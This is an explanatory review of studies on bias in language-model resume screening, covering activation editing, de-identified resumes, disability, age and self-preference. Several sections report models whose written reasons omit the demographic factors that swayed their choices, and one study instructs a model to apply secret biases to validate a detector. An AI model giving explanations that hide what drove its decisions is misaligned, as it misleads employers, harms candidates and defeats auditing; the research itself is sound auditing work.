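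An anti-bias instruction may have less bias to remove in the newest models. Gao and colleagues found no significant race gap in GPT-5.4-mini, the 2026 OpenAI model they audited. But their prompt gave only basic facts about the employer, and Karvonen and Marks showed that a model that looks neutral can show bias once the prompt describes the company. Repeating the audit with real careers pages in the prompt, with and without an anti-bias instruction, would show whether the newer model stays neutral.

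### Editing the signal inside the model

Karvonen and Marks proposed a guardrail that changes the model's internal computations instead of its instructions. A model passes lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. Some combinations of these numbers, called directions, track whether the text describes a Black or a White person, or a man or a woman. Their four-step method, affine concept editing, sets each activation's position along these directions to a neutral value.

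1. **Average each group.** The researchers run the model on short scenarios like those of Tamkin and colleagues and record the activations in each layer. For race, they compute an average activation $r_{+}$ for one group and $r_{-}$ for the other.

2. **Find the direction.** They subtract one average from the other and divide each number by its usual spread $\sigma$, so that the most variable numbers do not dominate:

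$$\tilde{d}=\frac{r_{+}-r_{-}}{\sigma+0.0001}$$

They then scale the result to length 1 and call it $u$. The small constant prevents division by zero.

3. **Find the midpoint.** The product $r\cdot u$ measures how far an activation lies along the direction. The neutral value is halfway between the two groups:

$$b=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_{+}\cdot u+r_{-}\cdot u\right)$$

4. **Move every activation to the midpoint.** While the model reads a resume, the method replaces each activation $v$ with

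$$v'=v-\sum_{d\,\in\,\{\text{race},\,\text{gender}\}}\left(v\cdot u_d-b_d\right)u_d$$

Suppose activations along the race direction average 6 for White candidates and 2 for Black candidates, so the midpoint is 4. The method moves an activation at 5.5 down by 1.5 and one at 2.5 up by 1.5. Both are now at 4, so later layers can no longer use this direction to tell the candidates apart. If the race and gender directions overlap, the two corrections interfere slightly and the result only approximates the midpoints.

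A simpler method sets the position to zero, but zero may be far from any value the model normally produces. When Karvonen and Marks tried this, the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers.

The method requires direct access to the model, so the researchers used it only on the four models whose weights are public. The table compares race gaps with the Meta prompt before and after the edit, again averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers are gaps in favour of Black candidates. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

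| Model | Race gap before | Race gap after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 73.19% | 69.48% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 79.92% | 79.82% |

Average race gaps fell below one point in all four models. The models lost little general ability, except for Gemma-3 12B, which lost more. The largest remaining gender gap was 2.4 points in favour of women, in Mistral Small 24B. Karvonen and Marks contrast their result with that of Nguyen and Tan (2025), who used a related method to remove about half of the racial bias in two smaller models, but found that it worked poorly on new prompts.

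The edit also worked when resumes signalled race through a college affiliation. The researchers compared Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, with Georgetown and Emory. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral Small 24B each favoured candidates from the Black colleges by 7.6 points. Afterwards, Gemma favoured candidates from the other colleges by 2.1 points and Mistral did so by 1.0 point. If these small reversals are more than chance, the edit slightly overcorrected.

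Some cases were less successful than the averages suggest. Under the instruction about hidden assumptions, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 3.6 points before the edit and 5.4 points after it. Under the long fairness statement, it favoured men by 3.2 points after the edit. These opposite biases partly cancel out in the average, but an employer would use only one instruction at a time.

Editing also changed the models' overall acceptance rates. With the Meta prompt, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates before editing, and 67% of both afterwards. In Mistral Small 24B, the rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%, while the rate for White candidates barely changed, from 34% to 33%. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that does not explain the Gemma-3 12B result, because removing a preference should not by itself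 raise both groups above the higher of the two old rates.

MMLU does not measure whether an edited model still picks the better candidate. Testing that would require pairs of resumes in which one candidate is known to be better, like those Castleman and colleagues wrote. The experiment also covered only two races, two sexes and technology jobs, and it usually left out a detailed job description. Employers who use a model through a company's online service cannot apply the edit themselves and would have to rely on the developer to do it.

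### What the written reasons leave out

An employer might try to detect discrimination by asking the model to explain each decision. Karvonen and Marks checked the explanations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o gave in the tests where these models showed significant bias. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any explanation that gave race or gender as a reason.

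The researchers then examined Claude Sonnet 4, which can produce longer reasoning before it answers. Under a milder selectivity rule, it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male ones. Its decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 resumes, and none of its reasoning for those resumes acknowledged a demographic factor.

One of these resumes described about twenty years of technical work, mostly in the military, and a degree in electrical engineering. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview, and its stated reason was that the experience, degree and leadership outweighed the poor formatting. When the name was Todd Baker, the model rejected the candidate, and its stated reasons were the poor formatting, the military background and the lack of experience at modern technology companies.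 Both explanations listed nearly the same strengths and weaknesses, and either would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one.

Some of the 63 changes may have been ordinary variation among borderline candidates, in which case the name had no influence for the model to report. But random changes would favour each group about equally often, so they can't explain a gap of 10 points. Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model's explanations may be more revealing in tasks it can only solve step by step. A resume usually offers plausible grounds for either decision, and the model can cite these regardless of what determined its choice.

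Asking models for reasons also doesn't reliably reduce bias. It helped in Karvonen and Marks's test with the Meta prompt, but the gaps returned under the top-10% rule. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models, found that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and may have increased it in some. Gerszberg and colleagues found that asking for reasons made models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone but did not consistently narrow the gender gap.

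Explanations can be unfair even when decisions are not. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that rejects two equally qualified candidates. The model tells the candidate with a White man's name which experience was missing and encourages him to apply again, but gives the candidate with a Black woman's name one dismissive sentence. An audit that checked only the decisions would miss this difference.

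Keita and colleagues measured a difference of this kind in the rationales of five models, which described female versions of a resume with more adjectives for warmth and fewer for agency. Most of this difference came from the gendered wording the researchers had put into the resumes. The names, titles and pronouns rarely had a significant effect of their own, so the models were mainly repeating the resumes' wording.

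### An automated search for unstated influences

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance which influences to look for, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated search that proposes influences to test. A language model reads 30 applications and lists attributes that might affect a decision, such as gender, religion or formal writing. This model never sees the decisions of the model being tested. A second language model then writes two versions of each application that differ in one attribute, and the model being tested decides on both and explains its reasoning.

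An attribute counts as an unstated influence if it meets two conditions. First, McNemar's test must show that the discordant pairs favour one version, after a strict correction for the number of attributes tested. Second, the reasoning must seldom cite the attribute as a justification:

$$\frac{\text{discordant pairs in which the reasoning cites the attribute}}{\text{all discordant pairs}}\leq 0.3$$

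"Unstated" therefore means that the model leaves the attribute out of its reasoning in most, but not all, of the relevant cases. A language model judges whether the reasoning cites the attribute, and it agreed with the researchers in 84 of 100 sampled cases.

To test the whole procedure, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply particular biases, either secretly or openly. The procedure found 85% of the secret biases, identified the direction of each one it found, and correctly excluded all of the open ones.

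They searched for unstated influences in hiring, loan approval and university admissions. The hiring test used the resumes from Karvonen and Marks's study. In six of the seven models (Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4), they found 22 gender effects, all in favour of women, and 21 race or ethnicity effects, all in favour of minorities.

These 43 discoveries are not all independent, because the search often tested the same trait in several ways, for example by changing a first name in one test and a pronoun in another. The gender effects come from 12 combinations of model and task, and the race and ethnicity effects from 10. The pattern is still consistent, and it is unlikely to result from how the search words its attributes. Women came out ahead whether a test treated being male or being female as the attribute to add.

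The size of the effects is less certain. Arcuschin and colleagues found hiring effects of about 3 to 5 percentage points, while Karvonen and Marks found effects of up to 12. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning their models wrote before deciding, and describe their figures as lower bounds because their strict tests miss weaker effects. But strict tests can also exaggerate the effects they find, because a small effect is more likely to pass when chance has enlarged it. When the researchers rewrote the applications three times for Gemma 3 12B, the female version's advantage for one attribute ranged from 0.2 to 2.0 points.

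The bias also doesn't always favor the same groups. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found that men with Chinese or White backgrounds did better than women with Malay or Indian backgrounds when hobbies, languages and similar details were the only clues to ethnicity and gender.

### Influences that the models cited openly

In hiring, the search started with 90 attributes for each of the six models, or 540 tests in total. It dropped 354 of these, about two thirds, because the model's reasoning cited the attribute too often. Many of the dropped tests involved ordinary considerations, such as international experience or how close the candidate lived to the office, but some involved gender or race.

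The counts of 22 to 0 and 21 to 0 therefore include only influences that passed this filter. They would not include a model that openly marked a candidate down for being a woman. The search also discarded many attributes before measuring their effect, so nobody knows which group those would have favoured.

Arcuschin and colleagues found open citations of race where Karvonen and Marks found none, but the two studies used different material and different standards. Arcuschin and colleagues' variations sometimes added an affiliation or an explicit phrase such as "male Director", which gives a model more to comment on than a name does. They also counted indirect references to the attribute and statements that it was not a factor.

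The seventh model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, mentioned demographic attributes most openly. One race-related attribute appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. One response described a candidate named Shanice as probably from an underrepresented minority. Its university admissions responses sometimes counted such a background in the applicant's favour, while its loan responses called it irrelevant. These mentions help an auditor see what the model has inferred, but they do not prevent bias. The search still found two unstated preferences for Black-sounding names in Grok's hiring decisions.

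Training a model to reason at length may not make its explanations more complete either. Arcuschin and colleagues used the loan applications to compare QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without that training. They found the same number of unstated influences in both models, and the two cited almost the same share of attributes.

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models, but they call this a hypothesis because they didn't test any model both before and after post-training. The studies that made this comparison found overcorrection in only a few cases. The hiring test also covered only software engineering jobs, so it cannot show whether women would have the same advantage in nursing.

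## Does removing names and other identifiers help?

Removing names stops a model from reacting to them, but it does not hide a candidate's group if the rest of the resume reveals it. In an audit where only the name differs, deleting the name makes the two applications identical, so any gap in how the model treats them has to disappear. Real candidates also differ in the languages they speak, the schools they attended and the way they describe their work. Models can often infer ethnicity and sex from such details, and two studies from 2026 found that the details can also change decisions. Deleting all of them would remove useful information about the candidates.

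### What de-identified screening removes

De-identified screening deletes the details that directly identify a candidate, mainly the name, contact details, titles and pronouns, before the model reads the application. Deletion works even if the model does not follow instructions to ignore sex. In Rozado's comparisons, for example, the preference for women disappeared when neutral labels replaced the names.

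Even without names and other identifiers, an application can contain proxies, which are details that tend to go with race or sex. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps when a college was the only clue to race. Time away from work can also be a proxy. Pursuit's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*, from the University of Melbourne, reports that ChatGPT ranked parents lower in every occupation tested, and notes that women's CVs are more likely to show parental leave.

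A model may be able to identify a candidate's group without using that information in its decision. Chen and Xiao's models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time, yet the scores they gave showed no visible difference between minority and Anglo versions. A study of de-identification therefore has to measure both what the model can infer and whether its decisions change.

### Anonymised resumes in Singapore

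For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Bryan Tan and colleagues collected 100 job descriptions from Singapore, five for each of 20 occupations, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a resume without a name for each job. They then added a section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested the candidate was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or White man or woman. They wrote five versions of this section for each of the eight groups. One version for a Chinese man said that he spoke English and Mandarin, led the hardware team of a robotics club and built his own computers. One for an Indian woman said that she spoke English and Tamil and taught classical dance to girls at a community centre. Including the original resumes, this made 4,100 documents.

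The 18 models came from eight developers and included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 Fast. Tan and colleagues first tested how well models could recover each candidate's group. They measured this with the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,p\,r}{p+r}$$

where $p$ is the share of the model's guesses for a group that are right and $r$ is the share of that group's members it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. Averaged over the groups, the tested models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. A panel of 32 working professionals did about as well, with 1.00 and 0.96.

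The next table shows how Gemini 3 Flash's scores changed with the amount of information on the resume.

| Lines left on the resume | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |
| Languages | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.861 |
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |

A language line was enough to reveal ethnicity, while gender emerged gradually from the other three. Deleting the language line might not hide ethnicity, however. The researchers always removed that line last, so they never tested whether a model could guess ethnicity from a resume that kept its Malay dance or mosque volunteering but listed no languages. The prompt also told the model to guess from stereotypes, so the scores measure what a model can infer when asked. A model that is screening candidates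 may not make the same inference.

### Did the markers change decisions?

They did, by modest amounts. In one test, each model compared a resume with and without the extra section, in both orders, and could declare a tie. The table gives the average share of points that each group's versions won, with a tie counting as half a point. A model that ignored the section would give every group 50%.

| Jobs | Chinese | White | Malay | Indian |
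|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male (25) | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Mostly female (25) | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Balanced (50) | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |
| All 100 | 63.2% | 60.2% | 58.8% | 58.0% |

Every group gained from having the section, and the Chinese versions gained about five points more than the Indian ones.

In the other test, the models scored each resume separately from 1 to 100, and Tan and colleagues counted how often each group's versions reached the highest score for a job. If the markers made no difference, all versions would tie at the top and the rate would be 100%. The rate averaged about 30%, and in a typical model the best and worst groups were only 6.3 percentage points apart, so most of the shortfall from 100% was common to every group. Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of eight groups, but the order was too consistent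 across models for chance to be the main cause. Chinese men usually did best and Malay women worst.

The scoring prompt instructed models to use the full range of scores, which could have exaggerated small differences. Tan and colleagues reran the test on four smaller models with an instruction to give identical candidates identical scores. The average gap between the best and worst groups fell only slightly, from 6.7 to 6.1 points.

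A bigger problem is that some of the markers look like qualifications. Seven of the ten Chinese versions list a rank or office under activities, such as team captain or club president, compared with three of the ten White versions, one of the Indian versions and none of the Malay versions. The models ranked the groups in almost exactly this order, so they may have been rewarding leadership experience.

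Tan and colleagues partly answer this objection with a test in which only the language line differed. All four models still preferred the Chinese version on average, although the gap between the best and worst languages ranged from 0.8 points in Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 in GPT-5-mini. Ethnicity may not be the reason for this preference either, because about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese and a recruiter could reasonably value Mandarin even when the advertisement does not ask for it.

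The gender result is harder to reconcile with earlier audits. When models scored resumes separately, the men's versions ranked above the women's in all four ethnic groups, whereas most audits that used names or labels to test recent models found a preference for women. Stating a candidate's sex may trigger a preference for women, while typically male activities such as robotics may raise scores when the sex isn't stated. If so, de-identification could reverse a gender gap instead of closing it. Researchers could check this by testing the same resumes with and without names, but Tan and colleagues tested only nameless ones.

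### Resumes written by a model

Candidates increasingly use chatbots to write the resumes that models screen, and a chatbot can add demographic clues that the candidate never supplied. Armstrong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 included markers of immigration, such as non-native English, in resumes it wrote for Asian and Hispanic candidates.

*Automating inequality?*, a study published in PNAS in November 2026 and publicised by Bocconi University, followed resumes from writing through screening. Six models wrote 35,280 resumes, 60 per model for each of 98 occupations, with the candidate's gender assigned at random. The models then evaluated candidates and suggested salaries (Bot Mutiny, *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*, 2026). The six were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek 3.2 (Antipov, *Топовые нейросети поймали на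 сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, 2026).

The women's resumes more often stressed friendliness, helpfulness and a willingness to take on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. The researchers deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a separate program to guess the assigned gender from the wording. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Bot Mutiny notes that this result does not measure how well an employer could identify the gender of real applicants. The program learned from text in which models had exaggerated the difference between men and women, and people writing about themselves may differ less.

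Antipov reports that the evaluations were biased in two ways. Models could score the same document differently when the stated gender changed from female to male, and the wording they had used for each gender also affected the result. Removing identifiers would eliminate only the effect of the stated gender.

The wording of the typically female resumes may have lowered their scores because the models inferred the candidate's sex from it and marked her down, or because they gave helpfulness less weight than technical achievement in an electrician of either sex. Labeling these resumes as men's would test which explanation is right. If their scores rose to the level of the other men's resumes, the cause was the candidate's sex, and if they stayed low, it was the wording itself. Either way, a woman who let a chatbot write her resume could lose points for a description she did not choose.

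### Opposite gaps in different occupations

The gender gap in screening scores averaged close to zero across all occupations. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold at most 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. In a simulation of the first screening stage, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass in occupations that are less than 10% female.

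An average hides such gaps because it adds them up with their signs. If $g_j$ is the gap in occupation $j$ and $w_j$ is that occupation's share of the applications in the audit, the average gap is

$$\bar g=\sum_j w_j\,g_j$$

Suppose a model favours men by 4.8 points for male-dominated jobs, favours women by 4.8 points for female-dominated jobs, and favours neither for mixed jobs. An audit with equal numbers of applications for each group would show an average gap of zero, although two thirds of the applications are for jobs where the model discriminates. If 60% of the applications were for male-dominated jobs and 20% for each of the other groups, the average gap would be 1.9 points in favour of men. An audit weighted towards female-dominated jobs such as nursing and teaching would show a gap in favour of women.

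These gaps cancel out when added together, but a woman rejected for a job as a mechanic gains nothing when another woman gets an interview for a nursing job. Both decisions also help keep the occupations segregated.

Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School suggests in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that earlier studies contradicted each other because opposite gaps cancelled out. This may explain some of the disagreement, but not the results of Wang, Shen and Thaler or of the audit with Japanese resumes, which found a preference for women even in jobs associated with men. The project's own results have also changed. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), which appears to describe an earlier version of the study, reported that the models discriminated against women overall. The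 later version tested newer models, which may account for the difference.

The obvious remedy is to report a separate gap for each occupation, but this takes far more data than an overall average. Suppose an auditor submits $n$ men's and $n$ women's resumes for one occupation, all different, and half of them pass. The standard error of the gap is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

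With 200 resumes for each sex, the standard error of the gap is 5 percentage points, so chance alone would often produce a gap as large as 4.8 points. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 5,000 resumes for each sex. Submitting each resume under both sexes would require fewer, because differences in quality cancel out within a pair. An auditor can also group occupations by their share of women, as the PNAS study did, provided that the groups are chosen before looking at the results.

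A gender gap remained in salary advice. When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the models suggested 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. When the prompt gave a first name instead, five of the six models still suggested less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT-5.4 tended to suggest more for women.

The researchers also tried to correct the scores with instructions. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed little. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, regardless of occupation, according to SMC España. This greatly overcorrected the gap in male-dominated jobs, where women had been about 2.7% behind, and widened women's existing lead in female-dominated jobs. No single bonus for women could close both gaps, because one already favoured them.

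### What deletion costs

If names are not the only clue, an employer could also delete hobbies, languages and memberships, but these may be evidence of what work a candidate can do. A clinic with many Malay-speaking patients needs to know which nurses speak Malay. In Tan and colleagues' comparisons, every group did better with the models when resumes included the extra section. Deleting the section from all resumes would treat the groups alike, but it would hurt candidates whose best evidence of leadership comes from outside paid work.

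Removing information can also make bias worse. *JobFair*, by Wang and colleagues, distinguishes statistical bias, which shrinks when the model learns more about the applicant, from taste-based bias, which does not. A model with a statistical bias uses gender to fill in what the resume leaves out, so if the remaining text still reveals the candidate's gender, deleting other details could widen the gap between men and women. However, *JobFair* found statistical bias in only two of the ten models it tested. In the others, the disadvantage for men stayed about the same regardless of the resume's length.

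The PNAS study found a similar result for writing. When the researchers supplied detailed information about education and experience, the resumes that models wrote for men and women became more alike, but the models' evaluations of them were still biased. Candidates who use a chatbot to write a resume therefore have good reason to give it specific facts and check which ones it leaves out, but this will not protect them from a biased screener.

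A more careful approach is to replace a revealing detail with a general one. "President, Chinese Chess Club" could become "president of a student society", which still shows leadership but removes most of the clue to ethnicity. However, a language model asked to do the rewriting might introduce gendered wording, as the six models did. An employer would need to test whether the edited resumes still distinguish strong candidates from weak ones, and whether a classifier can still infer the candidates' demographic groups.

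Developers can also change the model instead of the resume. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues propose reducing the gender information that a recruitment model learns from. This could leave the applicant's text intact, but an employer who rents a finished model cannot use this method.

Employers who de-identify applications still need to know applicants' race and sex to check the results. They can collect this information separately, keep it away from the model, and use it only to compare selection rates by group and occupation.

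## What happens to older candidates, disabled candidates and others?

Protection against bias appears to be uneven. Some models that favour women and Black candidates put disabled candidates at a disadvantage, and some do the same to older ones. The evidence is strongest for disability, because two studies found this contrast within a single experimental setup. For age, the result depends on whether the older candidate also has more experience. The college a candidate attended makes little difference in newer models. The largest preference researchers have measured is for text the models wrote themselves over text written by people.

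Bias is harder to identify for these traits than for race or sex, because some of them can matter for the job. Unlike a name, a degree gives some information about whether someone can do the work, and a graduation date shows how long they have had to gain experience. A gap by age or education could therefore arise through job-relevant qualifications or through demographic proxies, so *PopResume* (2026), a method for auditing resume screeners, separates the two.

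### Awards that lowered a candidate's rank

In an early test of disability bias, *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) used the real CV of one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science. The researchers added four lines to it: a leadership award for which she was a finalist, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation. They wrote six versions of these lines, one about disability in general and five about particular conditions. GPT-4 then ranked each enhanced CV against the original for a student research job at a large software company.

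The table shows how often the enhanced CV came first in ten trials. The last column gives the results after the researchers tried to correct the bias.

| Condition named in the added lines | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with disability instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 60 | 15 | 37 |

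The enhanced CV contained everything in the original plus four achievements, so it should have come first every time. Even if the achievements added no value, a random choice would have put it first about 30 times, give or take 4. In a separate check, GPT-4 did not penalise extra awards unrelated to disability, which suggests that the disability label caused the drop.

GPT-4's explanations fit this pattern. They described the autism version as placing less emphasis on leadership, although that version listed an additional leadership award. They often wrongly treated the awards as diversity work and then described the candidate's research as narrow.

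To reduce the bias, Glazko and colleagues built a customised GPT-4 with OpenAI's no-code editor. The editor only adds standing instructions, so this is a guardrail in the prompt, although they call it training. They instructed the model to review CVs "through the lens of disability justice and diversity". The enhanced CV then came first more than twice as often, except for depression, but only the gains for deafness and for disability in general were statistically significant.

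This is a correction if the added lines count as merit, since the stronger CV still lost 23 of the 60 comparisons. But the experiment cannot show whether the instructed model was rewarding the achievements or the disability. It also tested only one CV, one job and one model, which is now several generations old.

### Answering the disability question on a form

Many companies ask applicants to state their sex, race and disability status on a form separate from the CV. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested what happens if a model sees the answers. They gave GPT-4o mini and four small open models three profiles with the same name, sex and race. One candidate reported having or having had a disability, one reported having none, and one declined to answer. The researchers told each model that the candidates had similar qualifications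 and instructed it to pick one. They repeated the test for 16 occupations in fields where disabled and non-disabled people have similar employment rates.

All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often in every occupation. If each model made the roughly 102,000 choices that the paper reports, the published test statistics imply that this candidate was chosen between 70% and 74% of the time overall, compared with 33% by chance. Llama 3.2 and Mistral 7B chose candidates who declined to say whether they had a disability more often than those who disclosed one, but GPT-4o mini did the opposite.

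In a second experiment, the models chose between a man and a woman of the same race. All five clearly preferred women when the profiles did not mention disability, and four did when both candidates had disclosed a disability. An employer who checked these models only for bias against women would have missed their bias against disabled people.

Mistral 7B's explanations show the contrast. Its stated reason for choosing one man was that he had built a career "without needing accommodations". Its stated reasons for choosing a disabled woman over a disabled man were that a female perspective would help diversity and that her experience of disability could provide valuable insights. Both candidates had a disability, so the second reason could not explain the choice.

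The models had to choose between otherwise identical candidates, so the preference might disappear if ties were allowed. But the test still shows how the models break ties, and the disability answer was not a good reason to favor either candidate. The prompt's definition of disability covered conditions from migraine and diabetes to paralysis, so a "yes" was almost no evidence of whether the person could do the job.

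### How models discuss disabled candidates

*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested how models write about disabled candidates rather than which candidates they select. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a teaching or software job. The candidates were blind or autistic or had cerebral palsy, and some profiles also gave gender, nationality or caste. Another model checked each conversation for eight kinds of harm, such as doubting the candidate's independence or valuing the person mainly as a token of diversity.

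At least one of these harms appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates. Some harms, including tokenism, were 10% to 51% more common when the candidate also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste. Two widely used tools for detecting toxic text flagged none of the conversations.

The measures behind the 99.7% figure also count favourable remarks, such as a statement that people with the right tools can be just as productive as anyone else, so the figure does not mean that the models rejected disabled candidates. The prompt mentioned the candidate's disability prominently, which made the invented managers almost certain to discuss it. The study shows that models rely on stereotypes when they talk about disability, but a model could do so and still recommend the candidate.

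Disability differs from race in that an employer may sometimes have to consider it. Wang and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why post-training helped women and Black candidates in their study but worsened the penalty for disabled candidates. The usual norm is that race and sex should not influence a decision. For disability, US law also asks employers to make reasonable accommodation, which means adjusting the job or workplace to the person. A model that has learned only to ignore traits may mishandle one that can require a response. This could explain why a model raises accommodation at the wrong moment, but it would not justify marking a candidate down for an award or a "yes" on a form.

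### What ChatGPT assumes about women's ages

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), published in *Nature*, first examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Women looked younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. The researchers found the same association between gender and age in nine language models trained on internet text. They then tested whether it affects the resumes ChatGPT writes and the scores it gives them.

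In the first step, GPT-4o mini wrote 34,560 resumes for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names that the researchers had matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the women in these resumes were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. The name was the only part of the prompt that suggested any of these differences.

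In the second step, the model scored the resumes from 1 to 100. Scores rose by about 0.04 points per year of the applicant's age, after controlling for occupation and name. At that rate, the 1.6-year age gap between the invented women and men would lower the women's scores by less than a tenth of a point. The rise was 0.04 points per year steeper for men. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men.

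The assumption about women's ages is clear evidence of a stereotype, but the scores are much weaker evidence of a preference for older people. The model wrote the resumes itself and would usually have given older applicants longer careers, so the scores may reflect experience rather than age. The same problem affects the comparison between men and women, since the older men's resumes may have described stronger careers.

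### Older with more experience, or only older?

Bone and colleagues changed only the graduation date and found the opposite result, a penalty for older candidates. Their younger candidates were 22 to 35 and their older ones 45 to 58, so the older version of a profile had the same job titles and skills but a graduation date about 23 years earlier on average.

The two studies answer different questions, because Guilbeault and colleagues let experience grow with age, as it usually does, while Bone and colleagues held it constant. A recruiter might reasonably ask why someone had no more experience despite two additional decades, or whether an old degree was out of date. The recruiter might also prefer younger people, and a graduation date is not enough to distinguish these motives. A better test would vary age and years of experience independently and include older applicants who had recently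 changed careers, for whom a short record is normal.

Models' stated opinions are a misleading guide to their decisions. *BiasLab* (2026) had ten models judge whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and then the reverse. All ten strongly rejected the claim in favour of younger workers, and nine leaned towards older workers overall. Bone and colleagues tested different models, so the contrast with their results is only suggestive. Still, one would expect this contrast if post-training taught models to reject ageist statements without changing how a graduation date affects their decisions.

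### Education

Of these traits, a degree is the most relevant to hiring, at least when the job requires the knowledge. The name of the college is more ambiguous, because admission to a selective university is some evidence of ability, but the name of a historically Black college or a women's college also reveals the candidate's likely race or sex.

Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, varied both names and colleges. They made 80 versions of each of 400 real pairs of resumes and job descriptions from 40 occupations. The colleges were Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges and lesser-known universities. Twelve models scored the match from 1 to 10. The researchers then fitted a regression that sets weak effects to zero, and counted an attribute as influential in an occupation if its effect was not zero.

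By this count, college effects were more common than name effects. Names had no surviving effect in GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. College effects appeared in 20% of occupations with Llama 3 and 40% with Llama 3.1, so a newer version of a model can be less neutral than the one it replaces.

The effects in Llama 3.1 were tiny, however. On average, it scored graduates of historically Black colleges at most 0.03 points higher than Ivy League graduates, and graduates of women's colleges at most 0.03 points lower. In GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, every average effect was below 0.01 points. Some older models had much larger effects. The first Llama favoured graduates of historically Black colleges by up to 0.46 points, but it could barely distinguish a matching resume from a mismatched one.

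The names in this study were also a poor test of gender. The published list puts Juana and Joanna among the men, and Renato and Benjamin among the women. Errors like these would reduce the measured difference between the sexes and make names look less influential than colleges. The names meant to signal Black candidates were Zulu and Ghanaian, so the result may not apply to Black Americans.

The published averages compare the two special groups of colleges only with the Ivy League, which differs from them in prestige as well as in its students. Comparing Howard University with a mostly White university of similar standing would better show whether a model reacts to the race a college suggests.

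### Who wrote the resume?

The biggest preference in this literature is models' preference for their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* used 2,245 real resumes that people had written before chatbots became common. Each model read a resume without its opening summary and wrote a new one. The same model then picked the stronger of the human summary and its own, without seeing the rest of the resume. Both summaries described the same person, so only the writing differed.

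The study measures self-preference as the share of choices in which a model picked its own text minus the share in which it picked the human text. A model without a preference would score zero. Eight of the nine models scored between 26 and 98 percentage points.

The models might write better than many applicants, so the researchers controlled for quality in two ways. First, they used a regression to adjust for each summary's length, vocabulary, tone and sentence structure, and for how closely it matched the rest of the resume. After this adjustment, the five larger models still preferred their own summaries by 67 to 82 points. GPT-4o had the strongest preference, at 82 points, which means it would choose its own summary over an equally good human one about 91% of the time. Two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, preferred their own by 28 and 12 points.

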